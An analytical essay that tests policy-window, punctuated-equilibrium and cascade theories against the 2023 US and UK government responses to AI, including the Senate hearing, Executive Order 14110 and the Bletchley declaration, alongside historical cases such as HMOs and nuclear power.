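# Policy windows, punctuated equilibrium and cascades as explanations of government action on AI in 2023

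## What did governments do about AI in 2023, and why is the explanation disputed?

In 2023 the US Senate, the White House and the British government turned to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) within about six months of one another. Congress had talked about AI for years and passed the National AI Initiative Act in 2020, but little of that talk concerned danger. The arrival of powerful new chatbots then set off what APS News, in *Congress Scrambles to Steer AI Development* (2023), called a "frenzy of activity". A year earlier, AI had been "barely on Washington's radar screen", according to the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023).

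Scholars have used policy windows, punctuated equilibrium and cascades to explain sudden government action. They developed all three explanations by studying older subjects, long before 2023. Each seems at first to fit that year's events, so it is hard to tell which is right.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language, to the public on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). It had 100 million users in January 2023, according to *2024 AI Policy Forecast* (Allen and Adamson, 2024), a Washington think tank's review of the year. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI presented GPT-4, a much stronger model.

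Eight days later, according to the date on the letter's page, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute and its co-signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. By 29 March the letter had over 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023).

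The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet met President Biden on 4 May. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in the Senate. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety announced a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the prize-winning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 other signatories, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought that talk of monsters served to distract people from what the companies were already doing, such as taking data and building bias into their products.

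On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made safety promises to the White House. The law firm Jones Day, in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described them as eight non-binding rules, beginning with internal and external security testing. The White House announced them in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, in which it also promised an executive order and said it would pursue legislation. Biden signed the order on 30 October. Two days later the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

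Three of these events serve as test cases, and they differ a good deal in what they legally amounted to.

On 16 May a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI. The hearing produced testimony and a printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Hearings have no legal force, and no law followed from this one.

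Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines and used an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to require companies to report on their most powerful models. The order bound the agencies and, through them, companies, but any later president could withdraw it. That happened on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

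At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a text about the dangers of the most advanced AI, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its verbs are "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and it has no enforcement clause to penalize a country that did nothing afterwards.

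### Agenda, alternatives and decision

News reports from 2023 tend to conflate a government's agenda, the alternatives it considers and the decisions it makes. The agenda is the list of subjects that officials pay serious attention to at a given time. Once a subject is on the agenda, officials still have to choose the few proposals they will seriously consider, which political scientists call the alternatives. A decision is made only when a body with the authority to do so adopts one of these proposals.

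AI got onto the Senate's agenda quickly. *The Future is Here* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts five Judiciary Committee hearings on AI that year by 25 July. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, announced a plan for legislation in June and opened a series of closed-door forums in September. At a hearing in May, Senator Hawley said it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness".

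The witnesses gave the senators different advice on what to do about it. Altman suggested licences and compulsory tests for models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules where the potential harm to people was greatest. Marcus asked for independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, much as drugs go through clinical trials, and suggested an international research body for AI safety. Some members called for a new federal agency, according to a memorandum by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). These proposals partly overlap, but Altman's and Montgomery's conflict. Under Montgomery's, a company could train any model it liked and would face regulation only when someone put the model to a risky use, whereas Altman's might require the company to get permission before building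 it.

Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed a framework that, as the R Street Institute summarised it, included a new AI regulator, licences for high-powered systems and wider liability for developers. R Street opposed the licensing plan and doubted that any sweeping bill could pass. So by the autumn strong regulation had become a serious alternative with two well-placed sponsors, but the Senate had still not made a decision.

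### The instruments that recur

Licensing was the most restrictive tool under discussion in 2023. It requires a company to get a permit, which the authority can refuse, before training or releasing a model.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, in particular whether it could help someone cause serious harm. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers backed such tests before and after a model's release, in a statement the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). China had agreed to the declaration the day before but is not listed among the participants in that statement. Red-teaming is a form of testing in which people attack a system as an adversary would, to find its flaws. Biden's executive order defined it as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the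 developer.

The order required developers of certain models to report their training plans, who held the models' weights (the numerical parameters that determine their output), how they protected those weights, and what their red-teaming had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The government would learn a great deal from these reports, but the duty was lighter than a licence. Companies did not have to wait for the government's consent, so the duty alone gave it no means of stopping a release.

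Any such rule also needs a way to pick out the models that it covers, and here the order relied on a compute threshold, an amount of computation in training above which the rule applies. The Federal Register text gives these figures:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single arithmetical step
- for models that developers train mainly on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations, a thousand times less
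- for a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, together with a condition on how fast its machines exchange data

The figures for models and clusters are consistent with each other. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, running at that speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days. No real cluster runs at its maximum, so the actual time would be longer, but the arithmetic gives an idea of the scale officials had in mind.

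The order used computation as a proxy for danger. Its target was the "dual-use foundation model", a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs, or could easily come to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts to make biological weapons and evading human control. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but can find out whether a model fits that description only by testing it. That is presumably why officials chose a computation threshold, though they meant it as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce had set proper technical conditions.

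In the Bletchley declaration, governments described "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the time, along with some specialised systems that could cause comparable harm. A model at the frontier in November 2023 no longer counts as frontier AI once better models overtake it, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations stays the same until an official changes it.

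### Why "alarm, then action" settles so little

In John Kingdon's multiple-streams account, policy changes when advocates attach an existing solution to a recognised problem during a policy window, a short period of favourable politics. According to Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory, policy stays nearly fixed for long periods because institutions resist change, then changes sharply when attention to an issue and the common understanding of it shift. In Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's cascade model, a belief about a risk spreads because people hear a growing number of others voice it, and officials respond to the resulting demand.

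All three theories lead us to expect alarm first and government action afterwards, and one exchange at the May hearing can be read to fit each of them. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In Kingdon's terms, a senator was recognising a problem while a man with a ready solution sat across the table. For Baumgartner and Jones, the exchange would be a sign that the policy image of AI, the common way of understanding it, was turning from promise to danger. Kuran and Sunstein would notice one prominent person repeating another. But Blumenthal went on to suggest that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare", and this counts against the view that the alarm passed unchanged from the laboratories to the politicians.

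Observers at the time did not agree on the cause either. APS News credited the launch of the chatbots. Allen and Adamson mainly credited prominent figures who warned of catastrophe, and wrote that the extinction statement "immediately led to a rhetorical shift among global policymakers". Their account may be right about the summer and autumn, but it cannot explain the beginning, because the company heads had met Biden almost four weeks before the statement and Altman had testified to the Senate two weeks before it. Even for the later shift, their evidence is mostly the order of events.

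The participants' own words help a little, and they point in different directions. Montgomery told the senators that a period of focused public attention was "precisely the time" to build guardrails, which is very nearly how Kingdon would describe an advocate at an open window. The organisers of the extinction statement gave a reason closer to the cascade model. In a preamble that DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the gravest risks, and that they hoped to remove the obstacle. (Those at Bletchley spoke of a "narrow window" for action as well, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), but they had in mind the time before the next generation of models, not a policy window in Kingdon's sense.)

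Better evidence has to come from questions on which the accounts differ, such as where the contents of the policies came from. If advocates had solutions waiting, documents from before the alarm should contain them. The pause letter, published eight days after GPT-4, offers some support for this. Besides the pause, its signatories asked for new regulators, outside auditing, tracking of large pools of computing power, and watermarking, which means embedding marks in AI-made content so that others can recognise it. Eight days is little time to invent such a list. Seven months later Biden ordered reports on large computing clusters, but neither he nor the British government adopted the pause, the demand that had made the headlines. The resemblance between the letter and the order does not prove that one came from the other. NIST, the federal standards agency, had issued its own AI Risk Management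 Framework on 26 January 2023, and the order's drafters cited it. Officials may have built on the government's own earlier work.

The choice of venue, the body that takes up an issue and has authority to act on it, also needs explaining. In 2023 much the same alarm led to testimony in the Senate, reporting duties from the White House and a declaration at Bletchley. The rules of each body might account for the difference, but the strength of the alarm can hardly do so. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, reminded the May hearing that the founders had created the Senate to "slow things down". A president, by contrast, can issue an order on his own signature. Of the three theories, punctuated equilibrium deals most fully with such obstacles. A further question is whether advocates sought out the quicker venues or officials there moved first.

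The explanations also differ on how long the change should last. A belief that spread mainly by repetition might fade quickly and leave little behind, while a real punctuation should settle into a new and stable arrangement. Biden's executive order was revoked, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to review every action that agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation is weak evidence that the alarm had passed, because a new president can undo his predecessor's work for reasons that have nothing to do with whether anyone still fears AI. Better evidence would be what agencies, companies and the new safety institutes kept doing once nobody required it.

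## How does Kingdon's multiple-streams account explain sudden government action?

John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, thought that a policy solution often exists before officials notice the problem it is used to address. Its supporters wait, sometimes for years, for a problem that will let them make their case. When a government then acts within a few months, the action looks sudden partly because outsiders did not see how long the supporters had been waiting.

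### The garbage can

Kingdon adapted his account from a theory about universities. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organized anarchies", organisations whose members have vague and conflicting goals, do not fully understand how their own organisation works, and move in and out of its decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a choice (a contract to sign, a post to fill) arise more or less independently of one another. The theory is named after its comparison of each occasion to a garbage can, into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have to hand. The outcome depends on which of these happen to land in the same can. Cohen, March and Olsen call a solution "somebody's product", as when someone with a computer to sell looks for an office with a payroll to run on it.

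Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer simulation with ten choices, ten decision-makers and twenty problems over twenty time periods. They tried three settings for each of four features: the workload, the distribution of energy, who could take part in which choice, and which problems could attach to which choice. Combined with four orders of arrival, these settings made 324 versions. On average, the simulated organisations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. They often decided before any problem was attached to the choice, or after the problems had moved to another one. Under the lightest workload, they had 66 units of effective energy and needed only 22 to solve every problem, but 55% of their choices resolved a problem.

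These results support Kingdon's account less than they seem to. To keep the program simple, Cohen and colleagues replaced the stream of solutions with a single number for how efficiently effort produced results. The simulation therefore doesn't match particular solutions to particular problems, the process Kingdon built on.

Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government in Washington about health and transport policy. He conducted 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. (Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, a review of the research that followed, give the number as 240.) In his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (updated edition, Pearson, 2013), he reduced the four streams to three, which he called problems, policies and politics.

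### Problems, policies and politics

Officials put up with many bad conditions. In Kingdon's account, a condition becomes a problem only when people come to believe that the government should do something about it. He described three ways officials reach that point. They may see a change in an indicator, such as a death rate or the cost of a programme. They may get feedback on an existing programme from evaluations or complaints. Or a sudden, visible event such as a plane crash, which Kingdon called a focusing event, may draw their attention to a problem.

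Almost any event looks important once policy has changed, so the term "focusing event" needs a stricter definition. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm later, mainly to a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at practically the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects differed by field. Scientists and engineers concerned with earthquakes were organised and could use each new one to press for proposals they already had, whereas hurricanes had no comparable group.

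The release of ChatGPT fits Birkland's definition only in part. It was sudden, and senators learned of it when everyone else did. But it caused no disaster, so it counts only as a sign of possible greater harm, and the harm people feared most in 2023 would not have fallen on any one place or group. The other two routes explain even less. Officials had no indicator of danger from AI nearly as well established as a death rate, and there were few federal AI programmes to generate feedback. Kingdon's account of 2023 therefore depends largely on whether a product launch can draw officials' attention to a problem as a disaster does.

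The policy stream consists of proposals and the specialists who work on them, such as congressional staff, civil servants, academics and think-tank analysts. Kingdon described their world as a "policy primeval soup", where ideas float about, collide and combine, and most die out. An idea is more likely to survive if specialists think it would work, if it fits their values and those of the politicians who would have to vote for it, and if its expected cost is tolerable. Ideas also need time to gain acceptance, so advocates write papers, give speeches and introduce bills with no chance of passing to get others used to them, a process Kingdon called "softening up". Since specialists mostly recombine familiar elements, a successful proposal usually has a long written record.

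The politics stream includes the national mood, the balance among organised interests, and turnover in government. The mood is what politicians believe the public will accept, based on letters, meetings, the press and polls. Turnover can change the agenda suddenly, because a new president or committee chair brings different priorities. People in this stream bargain over support, while specialists in the policy stream try to persuade one another, so experts can think a proposal is excellent even when it lacks political support.

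### Coupling and the policy window

In this account, policy changes when someone joins the three streams, which Kingdon called coupling, and this can happen only while a policy window is open. Beforehand, a policy entrepreneur (a person or group that invests time, money or reputation in a solution) has developed a proposal and made specialists receptive to it. Then officials start to worry about a problem, or new officials take office. The entrepreneur must persuade them that the proposal addresses the problem they are worried about, even if it was written for a different one. Finally, politicians must see some advantage in adopting it. If any of these conditions is missing, the subject may stay on the agenda for a while, but policy does not change.

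A policy window can open because of a problem or because of politics. After a disaster, officials want a solution quickly, so they take one that is nearly finished. New officials who arrive after an election already have commitments and favourite ideas, and look for problems to justify them. Some windows open on a schedule, such as those for budgets and the renewal of expiring laws. Cairney and Jones report that Michael Howlett tested this with Canadian data and found that routine windows, which follow regular events such as elections, were far more common than random ones.

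Windows close for several reasons. Officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, even if they only held a hearing or set up a commission. They may have tried and failed, and not want to spend more effort on it. The event that caused alarm may drop out of the news, or a sympathetic official may leave. A window can also close because nobody had a workable proposal to offer while it was open. Entrepreneurs can do little about most of this, and Kingdon likened them to "surfers waiting for the big wave".

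### A worked case: health maintenance organisations

One of Kingdon's cases was the rise of the health maintenance organisation (HMO), which provides medical care to members for a fixed payment in advance. In the late 1960s the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes Congress had created in 1965, was rising much faster than officials had expected. Officials recognised the problem through this indicator, without a disaster.

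The solution was much older than the problem. The industrialist Henry Kaiser and others had long before pioneered group practices that took payment in advance, so doctors earned nothing extra by ordering more treatment. According to Remapping Debate's *Managed cost, mismanaged care*, Paul Ellwood, a paediatric neurologist, had been turning this model into a plan for national reform for years before 1971. He is widely credited with the name "health maintenance organization". His plan recombined familiar elements, much as Kingdon would expect.

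Richard Nixon's administration, which took office in January 1969, wanted a health policy of its own. Senator Ted Kennedy and Representative Martha Griffiths, both Democrats, were promoting national health insurance. In February 1970 Ellwood met administration officials in Washington and offered them HMOs. According to the political scientist Theodore Marmor, cited by Remapping Debate, the idea attracted the attention of "liberal Republicans from California", including Robert Finch, the secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. HMOs gave them a way to address rising costs without a government insurer. *HMOs Competition and Government* (1975) explains that supporters expected competition from HMOs to make other doctors more efficient too, which would hold down costs for everyone.

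Nixon recommended HMOs to Congress in February 1971. Later that year Finch's former department set a goal of 1,700 of them by 1980, and in December 1973 Congress passed the Health Maintenance Organization Act, which gave money to new HMOs and required many employers to offer one to their staff. This case clearly shows all three streams and the person who joined them.

Accounts differ, however, on whether officials sought a solution or Ellwood, as a policy entrepreneur, approached them with one. In Remapping Debate's version, the administration asked Ellwood for advice. Kip Sullivan, a critic of managed care, says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kip Sullivan on the Creeping Privatization of Medicare* that Ellwood went to Washington to present his plan because he feared that the Democrats' bills would otherwise become law.

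Sledge (2023) gives another account of how health insurance got onto Nixon's agenda. Nixon's staff were planning to replace the main welfare programme for poor families with a guaranteed minimum income, and the consequences of that plan meant they had to reconsider health insurance too. If Sledge is right, the subject came up more through the government's own planning than through outside pressure. A defender of Kingdon could still say that officials had recognised a problem, or that a new administration had opened a window. Almost any history of the HMO would probably fit one of these descriptions.

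### Can the account be wrong?

That flexibility is the most serious objection to Kingdon's account. If policy changes, a researcher can look back and find a window, and if it does not, the researcher can say that one of the streams was not ready. Unless someone can tell whether a window is open without knowing the outcome, the account cannot predict change, because it fits any outcome. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, thinks this flexibility makes the approach both popular and weak. One study that Cairney and Jones reviewed stretched the account a long way. Kingdon held that proposals survive if they are technically feasible, but Xufeng Zhu, writing about China, found that technical *infeasibility* had helped to bring about change. Zhu presented this as an application of the multiple-streams account, although Cairney and Jones think the finding nearly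 contradicts part of it.

Critics also doubt that the streams are separate. Robinson and Eller surveyed participants in policy on school violence in Texas and found that the same people discussed both problems and solutions. If one group does both, its members can describe the problem so that their own proposal is the obvious answer, and problems and solutions meet less by luck than Kingdon supposed. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) also object that Kingdon did not make clear who the actors in each stream are or how they interact.

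The objection matters for 2023 because some of those who raised the alarm also proposed remedies. At the Senate hearing in May, Altman was a source of the alarm, because of what he had once written about superhuman machines, and he also proposed licences. The Future of Life Institute warned of the danger and listed remedies in the same letter. Neither fits easily into a single stream. A defender of the theory can reply that streams are activities, not groups of people, and that one person may take part in two. Cohen and colleagues had already conceded that their streams were not completely independent, but treated them as independent to build a model. I think this reply works, but it weakens the theory, because proof that a solution existed before the alarm no longer shows that the alarm arose without help from the people who proposed the solution.

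Forty years of research have mostly not settled these questions. Michael Jones (Cairney's co-author, not the Bryan Jones of punctuated equilibrium theory) and his colleagues reviewed work published from 2000 to 2013, and their review appeared in a journal in 2016. In an early version, they found 1,933 publications that cited Kingdon's approach, but only 311 that applied it. Of these 311, 88% were qualitative, about a third discussed all five main concepts (the three streams, the window and the entrepreneur), and 39 stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones then looked closely at 41 articles, most of them from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, a leading user of the approach, had compiled to illustrate it. Even in this favourable sample, only three articles tested hypotheses, and they did not test the same thing.

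Researchers have seldom tested Kingdon's account in ways that could prove it wrong, but that doesn't mean it is wrong. Case studies in which the streams failed to join are especially useful for such tests, and Cairney and Jones mention two, from Burkina Faso and India.

Researchers continue to use Kingdon's multiple-streams account. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted another 334 applications in English-language articles between 2014 and 2022, and van den Dool and Qiu (2025), in *Policy processes in China*, found 156 more in Chinese. Some researchers have also turned to AI, including Khan, Shoaib and Arledge (2023), who surveyed the account alongside five other frameworks in *How to Promote AI in the US Federal Government*.

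### Hypotheses and a second window

DeLeo and colleagues describe an international network of scholars who have answered the critics by agreeing on shared hypotheses. Nicole Herweg, Zahariadis and Reimut Zohlnhöfer wrote the main statement of them. Put simply, some of their claims are:

- A subject is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, all three streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change.
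- A proposal that fails the tests of feasibility, values and cost is much less likely to get there.
- Entrepreneurs are more likely to succeed if they have better access to policymakers and are more persistent.
- A government is more likely to adopt a proposal if no second chamber or other body can veto it.

A researcher can test most of these hypotheses without first knowing the outcome, for example by using records made at the time to establish who had access to a senator or which bodies held a veto. But "ready" is still vague, so the researcher has to define in advance what would count as an unready stream. The hypotheses also concern likelihoods, so a single contrary case cannot refute them.

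The last hypothesis is part of an addition that Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Christian Huß proposed in 2015. Kingdon had mainly explained how subjects reach the agenda and said much less about how governments decide, so the three divided his policy window into two. In the agenda window, an entrepreneur joins a proposal to a problem and gets officials to take it up. In the decision window, politicians in leading positions have to find enough votes for it, by making concessions or by packaging it with something that others want. Institutional rules matter far more at this stage. Ellwood's idea took about a year to get from the meeting in Washington to the president's message to Congress, and nearly three more years to become law. A single window would have had to stay open for almost four years, although windows are supposed to be short.

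Howlett, McConnell and Perl think this sort of addition is not enough. They argue that three-stream models suit the particular aspects of policy-making they were designed for, but need further variables to cover the whole process. The second window is still useful for 2023, because it allows for one alarm putting AI on the agenda in several places but leading to very different decisions.

### What would have to be true of 2023

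If Kingdon's account is right, the solutions should be older than the window. For AI, that means documents from before ChatGPT's release that propose reporting duties, tests of dangerous capabilities or thresholds based on computation. The pause letter doesn't count because it came after the alarm had begun. A document published after ChatGPT's release may still have been largely written before it. NIST published its risk framework eight weeks after the release, and an agency is unlikely to write such a document that quickly. The early proposals also have to resemble the later policies in specific ways. An early call for "testing" is weak evidence, since almost anyone would think of testing a dangerous product, but an early proposal to make companies report training runs above a set amount of computation would be strong evidence.

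There should also be evidence that particular people took the proposals to officials, such as a meeting, a memo or a job in the right office. The disagreement about Ellwood is a reason to ask who made the first approach. In the United States, neither the presidency nor the Senate majority changed hands in the spring of 2023, so the window there was presumably a problem window. Kingdon would then expect officials to have looked for a nearly finished proposal. Britain is less clear, because Rishi Sunak had become prime minister only five weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Cairney and Jones add that governments outside Washington often import their solutions from abroad, so the documents that led to Bletchley need not be British.

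On Kingdon's account, proposals should have failed where the politics was unready. The Senate is the obvious place to test this, but the evidence of unreadiness has to come from before the failure, such as the number of committed votes, the position of party leaders or the strength of organised opposition. Inferring unreadiness from the fact that no law passed is the circular argument that critics complain of. A vague text can get past political obstacles more easily than a detailed one. Cairney and Jones found several studies in which a government adopted a vague solution and someone had to repeat the coupling later, sometimes at another level of government, to settle the details. The Bletchley declaration may be an example.

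The reporting duties in Biden's executive order are probably the best place to look for evidence against Kingdon's account. If officials devised them in the summer of 2023, and no earlier version exists in anyone's papers, his account fails for the order, however well the timing fits.

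## How does punctuated equilibrium explain long inaction followed by a jump?

Kingdon concentrated on the moment when a policy window opens, while Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones also wanted to explain the quiet years before it. They argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that the arrangements that keep a policy stable for decades also make its eventual change large. They took the term "punctuated equilibrium" from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

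Other political scientists had already borrowed the phrase "punctuated equilibrium", mostly to describe how governments react to outside crises. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) explain in *The Politics of Attention* that they meant something different. They think a crisis is seldom enough to change policy, and that much depends on what happens inside the political system after news of the crisis arrives.

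### Policy monopolies and how they break

Presidents and full legislatures never deal with most subjects. Instead, a small group of agency officials, committee members and lobbyists runs policy on each one. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly if the group controls the venue, which keeps opponents out of the decisions, and enjoys a favourable policy image, which gives outsiders no reason to interfere. Such an image usually links the policy to something that hardly anyone opposes, such as economic growth or scientific progress.

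In a policy monopoly, complaints tend to fade. Critics have to take their objections to a committee whose members sympathise with the industry and make small concessions or none. Systems theorists call this negative feedback, because the response to a disturbance reduces it.

The losing side can escape only by appealing to people outside the group. Baumgartner and Jones call this venue shopping. Advocates look for another body with some authority over the subject and members more open to a different image of it. In the United States they have many to try, since courts, state governments and rival committees often dispute who is in charge. Once a second body takes up the subject, its hearings or rulings make news, the coverage further damages the old image, and a third body then has a reason to claim some authority too. This is positive feedback, in which each change makes the next one more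 likely. It can destroy a monopoly within a few years, because the image and the closed venue had protected each other.

An image can change without any new facts. Jones and Baumgartner describe an issue as having several dimensions, which people weight differently. A dimension can get no weight for years even though specialists know it well. For example, officials once judged pesticides by how much they increased harvests and ignored their effects on the environment.

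### Nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power is the best-known case in the 1993 book. According to *Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, it was one of nine issues that the two men studied using public records such as congressional hearings and the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazine articles. They counted articles to measure attention and judged from each title whether the article was good or bad news for the industry. They coded the tone of hearings in a similar way.

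Congress had created the monopoly in 1946, when it set up the Atomic Energy Commission and a single committee to oversee it, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. From 1954 the Commission had to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate it, and most members of the Joint Committee wanted the industry to grow. Magazine coverage in the 1950s was largely about progress and cheap electricity. Congress held few hearings, and most were friendly.

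During the 1960s people began to connect nuclear power with environmental damage, danger to workers and the spread of nuclear weapons. Around the end of the decade, negative titles in the *Readers' Guide* began to outnumber positive ones. Hearings became more frequent and more critical, and committees new to the subject held many of them. Opponents also used the Commission's licensing proceedings and the courts. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Commission had to properly consider environmental effects before licensing a reactor. Congress split up the Commission in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

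Congress had already dismantled the policy monopoly when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. So the accident, though the obvious focusing event in the history of American nuclear power, cannot have broken that monopoly.

Punctuated equilibrium is weaker as an explanation of what happened to the nuclear industry. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, but building costs had risen steeply by then and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had forecast. Some of the extra cost came from stricter regulation, so the political and economic causes are hard to separate. Yearly counts of articles and hearings also can't easily establish whether the image or the venue changed first. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, warn that journalists often follow what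 policymakers are doing, and policymakers can manipulate the news. This is consistent with Baumgartner and Jones's theory, which expects influence in both directions, but a researcher needs dates more precise than the year to check the mechanism.

### Limited attention and institutional friction

In their 2005 book, Jones and Baumgartner extended the theory from single subjects to the whole of government. They argue that officials usually receive too much information from agencies, lobbyists, think tanks and citizens, and can attend seriously to only a few subjects at once. Specialists handle the rest by routine. As conditions change, the gap between the policy and the problem widens. When senior officials return to one of these subjects, they have years of accumulated error to correct.

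Even officials who are paying attention may be unable to act because of institutional friction: turning attention into a decision takes votes and time, and vetoes can block it. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with Social Security, the federal pension programme. After Congress amended it in 1939, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked for more changes, advisory commissions recommended reform, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Over the next decade Congress made only two very minor adjustments. Then in August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and greatly widened coverage. Real spending grew by 3% in the year before the law, 25% in the year after it and 37% in the year after that. Jones and colleagues, using Kingdon's term, say a window of opportunity existed throughout the 1940s. If so, the window was open for ten years before Congress passed the 1950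 law.

They express the effect of friction in a short equation:

R = βS − C

Here S is the strength of the signal that something is wrong, β is the benefit of responding to each unit of signal, C is the cost of acting, and R is the resulting change in policy. The institution does nothing until βS exceeds C. Without this threshold, C would only shift every response by the same amount, and a bell curve of signals would produce a bell curve of policy changes.

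A small invented example shows what happens when signals accumulate. Suppose that a problem gets worse by a few units each year, and that three institutions face it. One has no friction and responds at once to whatever is new. The others act only when the backlog exceeds a threshold, 7 for one and 15 for the other, and then clear the whole backlog. (To keep the numbers simple, β is 1 and the cost sets only the threshold.)

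| Year | New signal, and response without friction | Response with a threshold of 7 | Response with a threshold of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 9 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three institutions face the same problem, which never worsens by more than 4 units in a year. The institution with a threshold of 7 acts twice, by 9 and 10 units, while the one with a threshold of 15 acts once, by 16. So friction makes changes rarer and bigger. The large responses in years 5 and 8 don't follow unusual events, since the problem grew by only 2 units in each of those years. A journalist looking for the cause of the jump in year 8 would probably pick something that happened that year, even though most of the problem had built up earlier.

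The institutions in the table only catch up with the problem, but Jones and Baumgartner think that governments also overcorrect, because once a subject has officials' attention, they may give its most alarming side too much weight. Their example is the Bush administration's attack on Iraq, which rested on ambiguous signals about weapons of mass destruction. If the third institution had responded to its backlog of 16 with a change of 24, it would have overcorrected by 8. An outside observer can't tell catching up from overcorrecting without an independent measure of the problem, which was hardly possible to get for the dangers of AI in 2023.

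### High peaks, fat tails and kurtosis

Among several hundred policies, each with its own backlog, most are below their thresholds in a given year and change very little. On a plot of how much each policy changes, these form a high, narrow peak near zero. The few that have just crossed their thresholds change a great deal and form the long, or "fat", tails. Moderate changes are scarce because a policy's backlog is usually large by the time the policy changes at all.

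Supporters of an older theory, incrementalism, thought that officials take last year's policy and adjust it slightly. Jones and Baumgartner write this as Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where Pₜ is the policy in year t and εₜ is the adjustment. If each adjustment is the sum of many independent influences, the central limit theorem implies that yearly changes will roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Researchers can therefore compare incrementalism with punctuated equilibrium by looking at how actual policy changes are distributed.

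Kurtosis is one measure of that shape. It is the average of the values' distances from the mean, each raised to the fourth power, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power makes distant values count heavily. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and higher figures generally go with a sharper peak and fatter tails. The ten yearly changes in the example above are invented, so they aren't evidence, but they show what to look for. Their kurtosis is 2.2 without friction, 3.3 with the threshold of 7 and 8.1 with the threshold of 15.

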